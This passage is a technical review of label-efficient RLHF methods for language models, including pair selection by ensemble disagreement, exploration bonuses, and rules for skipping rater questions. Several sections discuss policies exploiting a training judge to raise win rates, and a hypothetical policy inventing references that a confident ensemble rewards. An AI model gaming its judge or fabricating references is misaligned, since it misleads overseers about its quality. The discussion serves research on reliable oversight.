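Here $C$ is a single-policy coefficient that compares how often each action occurs in each situation under the best policy and in the data. Ren and Xie also proved that no method can improve on the growth with $H$ and $n$. Comparisons between two trajectories give the same growth as numerical totals. Judging every step instead would remove one factor of $H$. The upper bound assumes that the learner can represent the true step rewards and the values that follow from them.

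If a task becomes twice as long, keeping the total error the same takes 16 times as many trajectories. The maximum possible reward also doubles, so keeping the percentage error the same takes only four times as many.

Measuring coverage step by step avoids some very large numbers. If a policy makes each of a response's 100 word fragments 10% more likely than in the data, the ratio is 1.1 for each fragment but $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, for the whole response. Song and colleagues' coefficient uses the ratio for the whole response.

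A small coefficient for each step is not always enough. Ren and Xie proved that if a task counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any method that learns from fixed data may need a number of trajectories that grows as $2^H$. For example, suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices between left and right. Data from random attempts contain both choices at every step, so the coefficient is just 2. But only about one attempt in a million opens the lock, and a failed attempt doesn't show which choice was wrong. If a rater could identify the first wrong choice in an attempt, a few dozen answers at most would be enough to find the correct sequence.

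## Sixteen candidate responses, 2026: choosing the pair to show a rater

New labels can fill gaps in the data only if raters see the right responses. A language model can write any number of responses to a prompt, and just sixteen make 120 possible pairs. If the budget allows one question per prompt, the developer must choose one of those pairs. In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that choosing the pair carefully and updating the models after every few dozen answers could cut the number of labels needed more than tenfold.

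### The experiment

The team trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models. The model had learned from example replies but had not yet had any RLHF. The team replaced human raters with a judge, a reward model trained on real human feedback and based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge scored both responses and then chose between them at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the one with the lower score.

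The prompts came from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. The team used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning the settings and 1,000 for the final test. Each training prompt produced one comparison, and the answers arrived in batches of 64. The team measured progress by having the judge compare the trained policy's responses with the starting model's on the test prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the judge would pick the trained policy's response, so 50% means no improvement.

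The experiment compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the compared responses | When the models change | Pair shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all the answers are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy in a series | Every 400 batches (25,600 answers), retraining from scratch on all data | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every batch of 64 | Random two of sixteen |
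| Information-directed | Current policy | After every batch of 64 | The two of sixteen that divide the ensemble most |

The offline method had some protection against overoptimisation, because the team saved the policy at regular intervals during training and kept the version with the highest win rate on the tuning prompts.

### Picking one pair out of 120

For each batch, the information-directed method goes through six steps:

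1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of the 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models scores every response.
3. For each of the 120 pairs, every ensemble member predicts the probability that the judge will pick the first response, and the program computes the variance of the 100 predictions.
4. For each prompt, the judge answers a question about the pair with the highest variance.
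5. The program updates the main reward model on the 64 answers, then each ensemble member.
6. The policy trains on the main reward model's scores, and the next batch begins.

Steps 3 and 4 use the ensemble disagreement rule that failed to beat random choice on some of the 2017 tasks. But the Atari ensemble had only three members. If predictions follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from three predictions has a standard error as large as the variance. With 100 predictions, the standard error is about 14% of the variance.

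A hundred separate nine-billion-parameter models would take far too much computing power to run, so all the members share the body of the main reward model, and each adds two small networks at the end. Together these networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. One network in each pair never changes from its random starting values, while the other learns from the judge's answers. With enough answers, the second network learns to compensate for the first, so the members come to agree. Their predictions still differ where there are few answers, because the effect of the random networks remains.

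This design takes little compute, but no member can use information that the shared body fails to represent. If the body represents a correct summary and a subtly wrong one in almost the same way, all 100 members will give the two similar scores and the variance will be low.

### "Positive" against "Neutral"

One prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers expresses a negative or a positive sentiment. Of the sixteen responses, the two that the ensemble disagreed about least were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The reward model would learn almost nothing from the judge's choice between them. The ensemble disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers.

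The team took this example from the untrained ensemble. Its members had not yet learned anything about preferences, so their disagreement probably reflected how differently the language model represented the two responses. The rule therefore favours pairs of dissimilar responses at first, and only later pairs that the raters' answers have left undecided.

A pair's informativeness changes as answers come in, so a list of informative questions compiled at the start would soon be out of date. Suppose half the members give "positive" an 80% chance of beating "Neutral" and the other half give it 20%, for a variance of 0.09. After the judge has picked the definite answer on several similar prompts, all the members might predict between 85% and 95%, which limits the variance to at most 0.0025. The program would then move on to another pair, such as a bare answer and one that adds an explanation.

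### A small push that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. To prevent this, the DeepMind team changed how the policy learns from each pair. If $p$ is the reward model's probability that a response beats its rival, the ordinary training signal for that response is $p - \tfrac12$. A positive signal makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. The team added a small positive constant, $\epsilon$, which it calls an affirmative nudge:

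$$\text{signal} = p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, the two responses would normally get signals of 0.2 and −0.2. Adding an $\epsilon$ of, for example, 0.05 to each changes them to 0.25 and −0.15.

One plausible reason this helps is that lowering one response's probability raises that of others, possibly including responses that nobody has compared. Song and colleagues' third response gained its probability this way. With the nudge, training pushes losing responses down less than it pushes winning ones up, which should keep more of the probability on responses the policy wrote.

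The team tried two other remedies, returning to a version saved before the collapse and making each update smaller. Both gave worse results than the nudge. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, did somewhat better than the offline method but much worse than the online one.

The methods also use a KL penalty, but its reference is a running average of the policy's own parameters instead of the starting model. Because the average follows the policy, the penalty slows the policy's change without limiting how far it can eventually move. Keeping the reward model accurate on new kinds of responses therefore depends on the fresh labels.

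### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that took the offline method more than 200,000. According to the paper, earlier work on choosing comparisons for language models had reported two- to fivefold reductions in labels, on a much narrower range of prompts.

The tenfold figure combines the gain from updating the models during training with the gain from choosing the pairs. The paper plots the win rates of the four methods as curves but doesn't give a separate figure for each gain. The other three methods all did much better than the offline method, and the information-directed method did best. Any other differences between the methods could account for part of these gaps.

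Periodic training uses the same recipe as offline training, except that it collects new comparisons from improved policies and retrains on them. Its advantage is therefore good evidence that fresh labels help. Compared with periodic training, online training changes the timing, but it also adds the nudge and trains the policy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, and on an extra batch of prompts that the judge never sees. Some of its gain may come from making better use of the reward model.

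The effect of selection is easier to isolate because the online and information-directed methods differ mainly in how they choose pairs. The information-directed method also has a larger network on top of its main reward model, but the team found that such a network did not improve the other methods. So careful selection seems to have helped, even compared with random pairs from the current policy.

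However, the same judge answered the training questions and computed the win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would appear to have improved. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when small language models were trained against a weak judge, win rates often rose above 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a much stronger judge, but the DeepMind paper reports only its win rates and a few sample responses, with no independent test. The DeepMind paper also says it isn't meant to give enough detail to reproduce the results.

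### The thousandfold projection

The abstract of *Efficient Exploration at Scale* includes a much larger figure, a thousandfold saving at one million labels. No one ran that experiment. The team fitted a formula to the win rates of the offline and information-directed methods and extended both curves:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. At $n = a$, the policy and the starting model win equally often. Each tenfold increase in labels divides the policy's share of losses by $10^b$, which halves it if $b$ is 0.3.

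A small difference in $b$ has a large effect when the curves extend this far. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times, and if it were 1.5 times as large, about 70 times.

The projection equates a million information-directed labels with a billion offline ones, so the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the team tested. The formula also assumes that win rates keep climbing towards 100%. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found in a forerunner of this study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, that performance levelled off under every method. They attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward models. If either curve levelled off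 before a million labels, the projection would fail.

### Questions about bad responses

The 2024 experiments, by Dwaracherla and three co-authors, tested the same highest-variance rule, with less favourable results. Dwaracherla and two of those co-authors later worked on the 2026 study. In 2024, the team trained only the reward model, not the policy, using an ensemble of ten and a simulated judge. Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the learned reward model picked the best.

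The highest-variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind a method called double Thompson sampling. This method draws two ensemble members at random and asks the judge to compare their favourite responses. If both have the same favourite, it draws again. The following made-up scores show how the two rules can differ:

| Response | First member's score | Second member's score |
|---|---|---|
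| A | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| C | −3 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −3 |

The members disagree most about C and D. One gives C a 12% chance of beating D and the other gives it 88%, so the highest-variance rule selects that pair. But both members rank C and D below A and B, so the rater's answer would not affect which response the system gives. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, the members' two highest-ranked responses.

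Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the highest-variance rule fell behind because it picks pairs for the information they give, whether or not that information helps to find good responses. Ellis and colleagues made the same objection to information gain in robotics. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many questions to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000.

The ensemble also helped the system recover from mistakes. For one prompt, the judge preferred one of two good responses 57.5% of the time. A method with a single reward model converged on the other response. With double Thompson sampling, the ensemble's predictions were sometimes wrong too, but they remained uncertain and eventually favoured the response the judge preferred.

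The 2026 comparison didn't include double Thompson sampling, so it is unclear whether that rule would have saved even more labels. The highest-variance rule's weakness probably matters less when the policy keeps learning. The 100 candidates in 2024 always came from the same untrained model and must have included many poor ones. The sixteen in 2026 came from a policy that had already learned to avoid much of what the judge disliked, so there were fewer bad responses to waste questions on.

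### Rewarding the policy for uncertain responses

Both DeepMind studies choose among responses that the policy has already written. If a good response has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing on each attempt, sixteen attempts will include it for about one prompt in 6,000. For the other prompts, no selection rule can show it to a rater. Some researchers therefore train the policy to write more responses about which little is known.

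*Exploratory Preference Optimization* contains a proof that waiting for such responses can take extremely long. In the proof, there are only two possible responses and the starting model rarely gives the better one. Online DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons of its own responses, may then fail to get close to the best policy for as many as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds of one comparison each, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$ this is only about six rounds, but at 0.01 it is about 134,000. A weak penalty would allow the policy to move to the better response, yet the policy can't learn that it is better until a rater has seen it.

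The paper's remedy, XPO, adds one term, an exploration bonus, to the DPO objective. In each round the rater compares a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. The bonus lowers the probability of the starting model's responses, so the policy has to give other responses more often. XPO is designed to move probability to unrated responses, which DPO did by accident in Song and colleagues' example. Raters can then judge the new responses in later rounds. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, XPO finds a nearly optimal policy even if the starting model rarely gives good responses. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer labels.

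*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method, SELM, which adds an optimistic term when fitting the reward. This steers the policy towards responses that might score highly. SELM improved the results of two language models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, on conversation tests, with little extra computation.

These bonuses don't keep track of which differences between responses raters have already judged. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed one that does, called DEPO. It describes each response by 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal activity. If $\psi$ is the difference between two responses' numbers, the bonus depends on

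$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale and $V$ is a table that grows with every comparison. Suppose 99 past comparisons were between responses that differed only in the first number, by one unit each time. If the table's entry for each number starts at 1, the entry for the first number has now reached 100, while the entry for the second is still 1. A new pair that differs by one unit in the first number gets a $b$ of $0.1\gamma$, and a pair that differs by one unit in the second gets $\gamma$. The policy therefore has more reason to keep producing the second kind of difference.

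Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with a reward model as judge. They compared DEPO with plain online DPO, XPO and POPO, another bonus method. The last column gives the share of variation between compared responses that lay along the ten most common directions. A lower share means broader coverage.

| Method | Win rate on prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Variation in the top ten directions |
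|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.5% | 36.1% | 69% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2% | 62% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 40.1% | 62% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6% | 59% |

In the first column of results, the error ranges of DEPO and POPO overlap. DEPO's advantage is clearer on AlpacaEval, which used a different judge. Most of the improvement came from online training itself, since online DPO raised the starting model's AlpacaEval score from 10.2% to 36.1% without any bonus. On a programming benchmark, where tests decided which of two programs was better, DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and online DPO solved 57.6%.

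Zhang and colleagues also tested which two responses to compare. Pairing two responses from the current policy led to a final win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% for pairing one from the previous policy with one from the starting model. The second method probably did worse because comparisons with the starting model were too easy.

An exploration bonus can reach responses that selection would miss, but it also makes the policy favour some responses because raters have seen little like them. The finished policy may still give responses that nobody has judged. Choosing among sixteen candidates doesn't create this incentive to favour unfamiliar responses.

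### Uncertain scores and uncertain winners

A third approach comes from optimal design, the branch of statistics that plans experiments to learn as much as possible from a given number of measurements. Its standard criteria favour pairs whose difference in reward is hardest to predict. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that these criteria can waste labels because they don't account for whether the winner is already clear.

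Suppose the reward model estimates that one response is 3 points better than another, with a margin of error of 2. The true difference lies between 1 and 5, so the first response is better. For a second pair, the estimate is 0.1 with a margin of 0.4, so the difference lies between −0.3 and 0.5 and either response could be better. Zhao and Jun's simpler method subtracts the size of the estimate from the margin. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the method selects the second pair to show the rater.

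DeepMind's rule lies between the two approaches. It measures disagreement in predicted probabilities, which change little once one response is far ahead. The probability ranges from 73% to 99% across the first pair's interval and from 43% to 62% across the second's. The first pair's range is still wider, but by much less than when measured in scores.

Zhao and Jun calculated how many labels their rule saves in a simplified case with $d$ unrelated questions. All but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a smaller difference, $\varepsilon$. A standard criterion spreads labels about evenly across the questions until the hardest is settled, which takes roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Their rule stops collecting labels for a question once its winner is clear, and needs roughly $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 questions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000,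 ignoring constants and logarithms.

In tests on Anthropic's public preference data, the method predicted choices more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. Its reward models also picked better responses from sets of eight, as judged by two other reward models, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun used a fixed pool of comparisons and trained only a simple final layer on top of a frozen language model. They acknowledge that how much a better reward model improves the final policy is still an open question.

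Zhao and Jun aim to get every winner right, which conflicts with the reasoning behind double Thompson sampling. Near-ties take the most answers to settle, yet choosing the wrong side of one loses very little reward. In the example, half of the 200 labels go to a question on which a mistake would lower the reward by 0.1 points. They reply that alignment also depends on finer distinctions between the other responses, so a reward model has to do more than identify the best one. This argument is stronger when the policy trains on many pairs, as in the 2026 DeepMind study, than when the system outputs only the top-scoring response, as in 2024.

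### When random choice does as well

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing pairs carefully rather than at random. They trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, using judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. Careful selection did not consistently raise win rates, and it made each cycle of questions and updates take about 20 times as long. They suggest that the current policy's responses are already so relevant and varied that the model learns nearly as much from random pairs.

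This is not a direct test of the DeepMind method, because the selection rule was different. It first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference between the policy's implied scores. A large difference means that the policy already predicts a particular winner. If that prediction is right, the rater's answer adds little information. The experiments also had no ensemble and no separate reward model for the policy to train on.

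DeepMind's online method also used random pairs from the current policy, and the highest-variance rule still beat it. The different results may be due to the ensemble, the larger model, the wider range of prompts or the training recipe. Running both rules in the same set-up would help separate these explanations.

Selection did seem to make training more stable for the weakest model. When trained with random pairs on a task about harmless replies, the two-billion-parameter Gemma model lost about 10 to 12 percentage points of benchmark accuracy on average, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed. Selection improved stability much less for stronger models.

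The extra computing time need not be a serious obstacle. DeepMind's online method already generates sixteen responses per prompt, so choosing among them adds only the time needed to train the ensemble and score the responses with it.

### What changes with human raters

A simulated judge answers a batch of 64 questions almost immediately. Collecting 20,000 labels takes about 310 batches, one after another. In the 2018 Atari experiments, human labels arrived six hours apart. If people took that long over each batch, collecting the labels would take eleven weeks. Larger batches would be faster overall, but the policy would go longer between updates. Quality control adds further delay, as OpenAI found in 2019.

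The most informative pairs may also be hard for people to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns of this problem when programs select questions only for informativeness. A second example in the DeepMind paper suggests how it could arise with text. The prompt contains an article about a 1933 order against hoarding gold and a question about the main reason for the order. The pair with the lowest variance is two nearly identical sentences, while the pair with the highest is two long explanations that reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. A person would have to read the article and check both arguments to choose between these explanations.

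The simulations included random errors. In the 2024 study, the judge gave the same answer twice to a repeated question about 62% of the time. But the chance of an error depended only on the difference between the two scores, whereas people also make more mistakes when responses are long or technical. A rule that favours pairs of long or technical responses could therefore lower the quality of the labels.

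The DeepMind team left the choice of prompts to future work. Every prompt in its experiments used up one label, even if the ensemble largely agreed about all 120 pairs.

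## A limited labelling budget, 2024 to 2026: deciding whether to ask at all

If a reward model can already predict a rater's answer, the developer can skip the question and either drop the unrated responses or, as SURF did in the robot simulations, train on the predicted answer. Predicted answers cost almost nothing, but some will be wrong, and the developer can't tell which without asking a rater.

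### How AERO divides a batch

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, let an ensemble decide which prompts need a real answer. The ensemble has 20 small reward networks on a shared body, much like DeepMind's design. The first eight batches all go to the judge, so that the ensemble has something to learn from. After that, each batch of 128 prompts goes through these steps:

1. The current policy writes 20 responses to each prompt.
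2. Each ensemble member votes for the response it scores highest.
3. The program measures how divided the votes are and splits the batch into prompts with high and low disagreement.
4. For a high-disagreement prompt, the judge compares two responses. One is the favourite of a randomly drawn member, and the other is the response whose score relative to that favourite varies most across the ensemble.
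5. For a low-disagreement prompt, the program takes the pair with the most one-sided average prediction and records the predicted winner as the label.
6. The policy trains on both kinds of label using DPO. The reward networks train only on the judge's labels, so they never learn from their own guesses.

The measure of disagreement is vote entropy,

$$-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$. A unanimous vote scores 0, a split of 18 to 2 scores 0.33 and an even split between two responses scores 0.69.

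The cut-off between high and low disagreement comes from a formula that other researchers designed to separate the light and dark parts of an image. It picks the split that makes the two groups' averages as different as possible, allowing for the size of each group. If five prompts had disagreement scores of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, the last two would go to the judge. The cut-off depends on the batch, so some prompts go to the judge even when disagreement is low on nearly all of them. In the main experiment, the share of prompts sent to the judge ranged from 19% to 66% per batch.

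The members' votes can also split when two good answers are almost identical, so a filter removes pairs for which the members' individual predictions are close to 50%, roughly between 29% and 71%.

### What AERO saved

A reward model with eight billion parameters, rather than a person, supplied the labels, and it always gave the same answer to the same question. Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three other methods that train on the policy's latest responses. Online DPO compares two random responses, and COPO adds a bonus for unfamiliar ones. SEA, the closest to AERO, also selects pairs with an ensemble and labels some of them itself. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with the number of labels in brackets.

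| Model | Before training | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 38.9% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used less than half as many labels as online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. It clearly improved quality only for the Qwen model. For the smaller Llama model, the differences between AERO, SEA and COPO were within the margin of error, and the larger Llama model had only one run per method. The larger model's style-adjusted score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, was about the same after AERO training (17.2) as before (17.0).

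Across three runs with the smaller Llama model, AERO used 110,000 fewer labels than online DPO but needed about 160 hours of GPU time, compared with about 67 for online DPO. This is an excellent trade if people supply the labels, but less clearly so if another model does.

To test whether disagreement was a useful guide, Singhal and colleagues also sent the same overall proportion of prompts to the judge at random. Random selection gave a lower average win rate at every label count they compared. The automatic cut-off mattered less. A single run that always sent the 15% most disputed prompts to the judge reached a final win rate of 66% with 10,400 labels, compared with about 64% for AERO with 27,000. The judge that supplied the labels also determined these win rates, as in DeepMind's 2026 study.

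### A threshold with a guarantee

AERO comes with no proof that the questions it skips are safe to skip. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, proved such a result for a simpler problem. Prompts arrive one at a time, and the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the response, with weights the learner must find. For each prompt, the learner chooses two responses and calculates its uncertainty about the difference in their rewards, using essentially the same formula as DEPO's exploration bonus. The uncertainty is high when earlier comparisons gave little information about that kind of difference. If it exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$, the learner asks a rater to compare the two responses. Otherwise it gives its preferred response and learns nothing from that prompt.

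Two totals describe how well this works. One is the number of questions. The other is the *regret*, which adds up, over all prompts, how much reward the learner lost by not giving the best response. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Ji and colleagues proved that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{d^2}{\Delta} \qquad\qquad \text{questions} \le \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. Neither total grows with the number of prompts. With ten features and a gap of 0.1, the limits are 1,000 points of lost reward and 10,000 questions, whether a hundred thousand prompts arrive or a billion. A learner that asks about every prompt needs a billion questions for a billion prompts, and its regret bound keeps growing with the square root of that number.

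Each question reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, so at most about $d/\Gamma^2$ questions can have uncertainty above the threshold $\Gamma$. For a skipped prompt, the learner's margin of error is about $\Gamma\sqrt{d}$. If that margin is smaller than $\Delta$, the learner can't mistake a worse response for the best one. The threshold must therefore be about $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, which limits the number of questions to about $d^2/\Delta^2$.

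The limit for an earlier algorithm, AURORA, from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), also grew with the number of possible responses. According to Ji and colleagues, their limit is lower by a factor of that number cubed, which is 4,096 for 16 responses.

The guarantee is hard to apply to text. Setting the threshold requires knowing the smallest gap in advance, although Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values. A single prompt whose two best responses differ by 0.01 would raise the limit in the example from 10,000 questions to a million. The proof also assumes a fixed list of features, as Xiong and colleagues' analysis does.

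### From uncertainty to confidence

For language models, Ji and colleagues tested a different rule, ADPO. It requests a label only if DPO's implied scores for two responses differ by less than 1.5, which means that the predicted chance of either response winning is below 82%. Otherwise, the model trains on its own prediction of which response would win. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover this version.

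The change matters for coverage. Suppose a response is unlike anything in the labelled data, but the model scores it 3 points above the other response. The theory's rule would send the pair to a human rater because no earlier comparison tested that difference, whereas ADPO would use the model's own prediction as the label because it is so one-sided.

The experiment couldn't show how much harm this does when a policy moves to new behaviour, because all the responses came from a fixed public dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The program looked up a pair's label only when the rule required it. With 32,000 labels, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with all the labels and 57.3 before training. The lead over ordinary DPO came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.3 points higher on the other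 five benchmarks.

The model got worse at mathematics with lower thresholds, which mean more self-labelling. The scores below are for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems on which the model scored 27.9 before training.

| Threshold | Labels used | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16,000 | 20.4 | 48.4 |
| 1.3 | 24,000 | 24.4 | 47.6 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 28.5 | 45.5 |
| 1.8 | 43,000 | 29.3 | 43.2 |
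| None (ordinary DPO) | 62,000 | 29.7 | 41.9 |

With the lowest threshold, the model's mathematics score fell well below its starting level, while its TruthfulQA score rose. Ji and colleagues suspect overfitting and unstable training, so wrong labels may not be the only cause of the drop. But dropping the confident pairs altogether lowered the average score to about 58.5, so the predicted labels helped more than they hurt overall.

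### A small evaluator trained on the policy's own responses

ADPO took its self-generated labels from the policy itself, whereas an older approach trains a separate evaluator. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, first trained Llama 2 7B on a few thousand example conversations. This policy then wrote four responses to each of several thousand new prompts. GPT rated a small selection of the responses from 0 to 5, with reasons, and a second copy of Llama 2 learned to produce similar ratings. This evaluator rated the remaining responses, and the highest- and lowest-rated responses to each prompt became a training pair for DPO.

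The evaluator used 1,700 expert ratings to label 15,000 pairs. Training on those pairs improved the policy by over one percentage point on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Training directly on the 1,700 ratings improved it by less than 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues collected ratings of the policy's own responses because the original example conversations contained mostly good replies written by people. Ratings of those examples would have given the evaluator few bad replies to learn from and none in the policy's style. Rating the policy's responses meant that the evaluator's training examples came from the same model as the responses it later labelled.

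That match lasts for one round. Chen and colleagues stopped after that round, so their evaluator never rated responses from the improved policy. A developer who kept using it would face the same distribution shift as with any other old reward model.

### A model that judges every pair

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids training an evaluator. At each step the current policy generates two responses, a large language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice. The large language model judges every pair without any human raters, so there is no decision about whether to ask.

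Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid the distribution shift that affects an old reward model. A general-purpose language model did not learn its judgments from comparisons of an earlier policy's outputs, but it has its own gaps, and no human answers correct them during training.

People did rate the finished systems, which is stronger evidence than a win rate from the judge used in training. They preferred the online versions of three training methods to the offline versions about 66% of the time on average. When they chose among four summaries of a Reddit post, they picked the one from online DPO 58% of the time. The other three came from the starting model, a model trained by reinforcement learning with human feedback, and one trained by reinforcement learning with AI feedback.

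Guo and colleagues also found that telling the judge to prefer shorter responses cut the policy's average response to about a third of its previous length, while quality stayed above that of the starting model. Developers can use such instructions to correct an unwanted habit quickly, but a badly worded one would affect every label in the run.

### Thirty other models as the source of responses

All the methods so far that label new responses take them from the policy being trained. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead took them from a pool of 30 models in 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was not in the pool, although two larger Tulu 3 models were. A reward ensemble estimated each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate was, and a selection rule picked two responses per prompt.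 A language model, Qwen3 235B, judged them.

The rules differed in how they used the estimates. The first column of results gives the average improvement on four tests of the trained model, and the second gives the improvement of a separate reward model on *REWARDBENCH 2*. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Pair selected | Trained model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
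| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One response likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair that could plausibly have the largest gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | Always a 32-billion and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

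InfoMax, which selects purely by uncertainty, produced a worse policy than random choice. It favoured small, older models, whose erratic responses were hard to predict, so many comparisons were between two mediocre answers. Double Thompson sampling, which had done well in DeepMind's 2024 study, mostly paired two excellent answers. Both successful rules selected for a large difference in quality. A model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

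DeltaQwen needed no judge because it assumed that the larger model's response was better. It produced the best DPO-trained model, but the reward model trained on its pairs was much worse than one trained on random pairs, and the policy's advantage disappeared under two other training algorithms. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in always comparing the same two models. Apparently a policy can learn a lot from pairs that consistently favour better responses, but a reward model needs examples of the many ways in which a response can be better or worse.

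These results show that a model can improve a lot without on-policy responses. They don't show that other models' responses are just as good, because all the rules chose from the same outside pool. The results are also consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that a model learned little from other policies' responses when both responses in a pair were excellent, since Melikidze and colleagues got much better results by pairing an excellent response with a poor one. A pool of only the five largest and five smallest models worked nearly as well as all 30, but a pool of only the 15 largest did much worse.

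One round of training from a fixed starting point is also the easiest case for outside data. If the policy develops a new behaviour during training, responses from the 30 models may not include it, in which case the judge won't see it under any selection rule.

### Confident errors on new behaviour

A method that takes responses from the current policy can still miss a new behaviour if it skips questions when the prediction looks certain. Suppose the judge's early answers favoured detailed replies, and the policy starts adding invented references that make its replies look more detailed. All 20 members of an ensemble might vote for a reply with invented references. The vote entropy would then be 0, so AERO would record that reply as the winner without asking the judge, and train the policy to write more like it. The mistake would show up only if similar replies appeared on prompts where the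 ensemble disagreed for some other reason.

As in DeepMind's design, the ensemble's shared body makes this more likely. AERO does keep the predicted labels out of the ensemble's training data, so wrong labels may mislead the policy but don't reinforce the error in the reward networks.

Singhal and colleagues checked the predicted labels in a separate run of 100 batches by getting the judge's label for all 6,381 pairs whose labels AERO had predicted. The two labels matched for only 76.4% of the pairs, even though these were the pairs about which the ensemble was most confident. If the same rate held in the three main runs with the smaller Llama model, about 23,500 of their 99,700 predicted labels were wrong by the judge's standard, or 13% of all the labels that the policy trained on.

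The policies improved despite these errors, so a moderate amount of noise seems tolerable. Mistakes about invented references would do more harm because they would not cancel out as random ones tend to. The audit gives only an overall rate, without separating familiar responses from new ones, so we can't tell which kind of mistake was more common.

Singhal and colleagues also tried sending a prompt to the judge whenever the ensemble's best prediction for it was not confident enough. This raised the number of labels to about 38,000 and made the results slightly worse. It would not have helped with invented references, because the ensemble is unanimous and confident about them.

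Random audits can find such errors because the choice of question doesn't depend on the ensemble's output. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs with predicted labels, 50 involve invented references, and the ensemble gets 40 of those wrong, as well as 200 of the others. An audit of 50 random pairs has an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40, but on average it will include only two, along with ten unrelated mistakes. Someone would have to read the mistakes to notice the pattern. If invented references spread to half of all pairs, about 25 of the audited pairs will contain them, which is enough to retrain the reward model.

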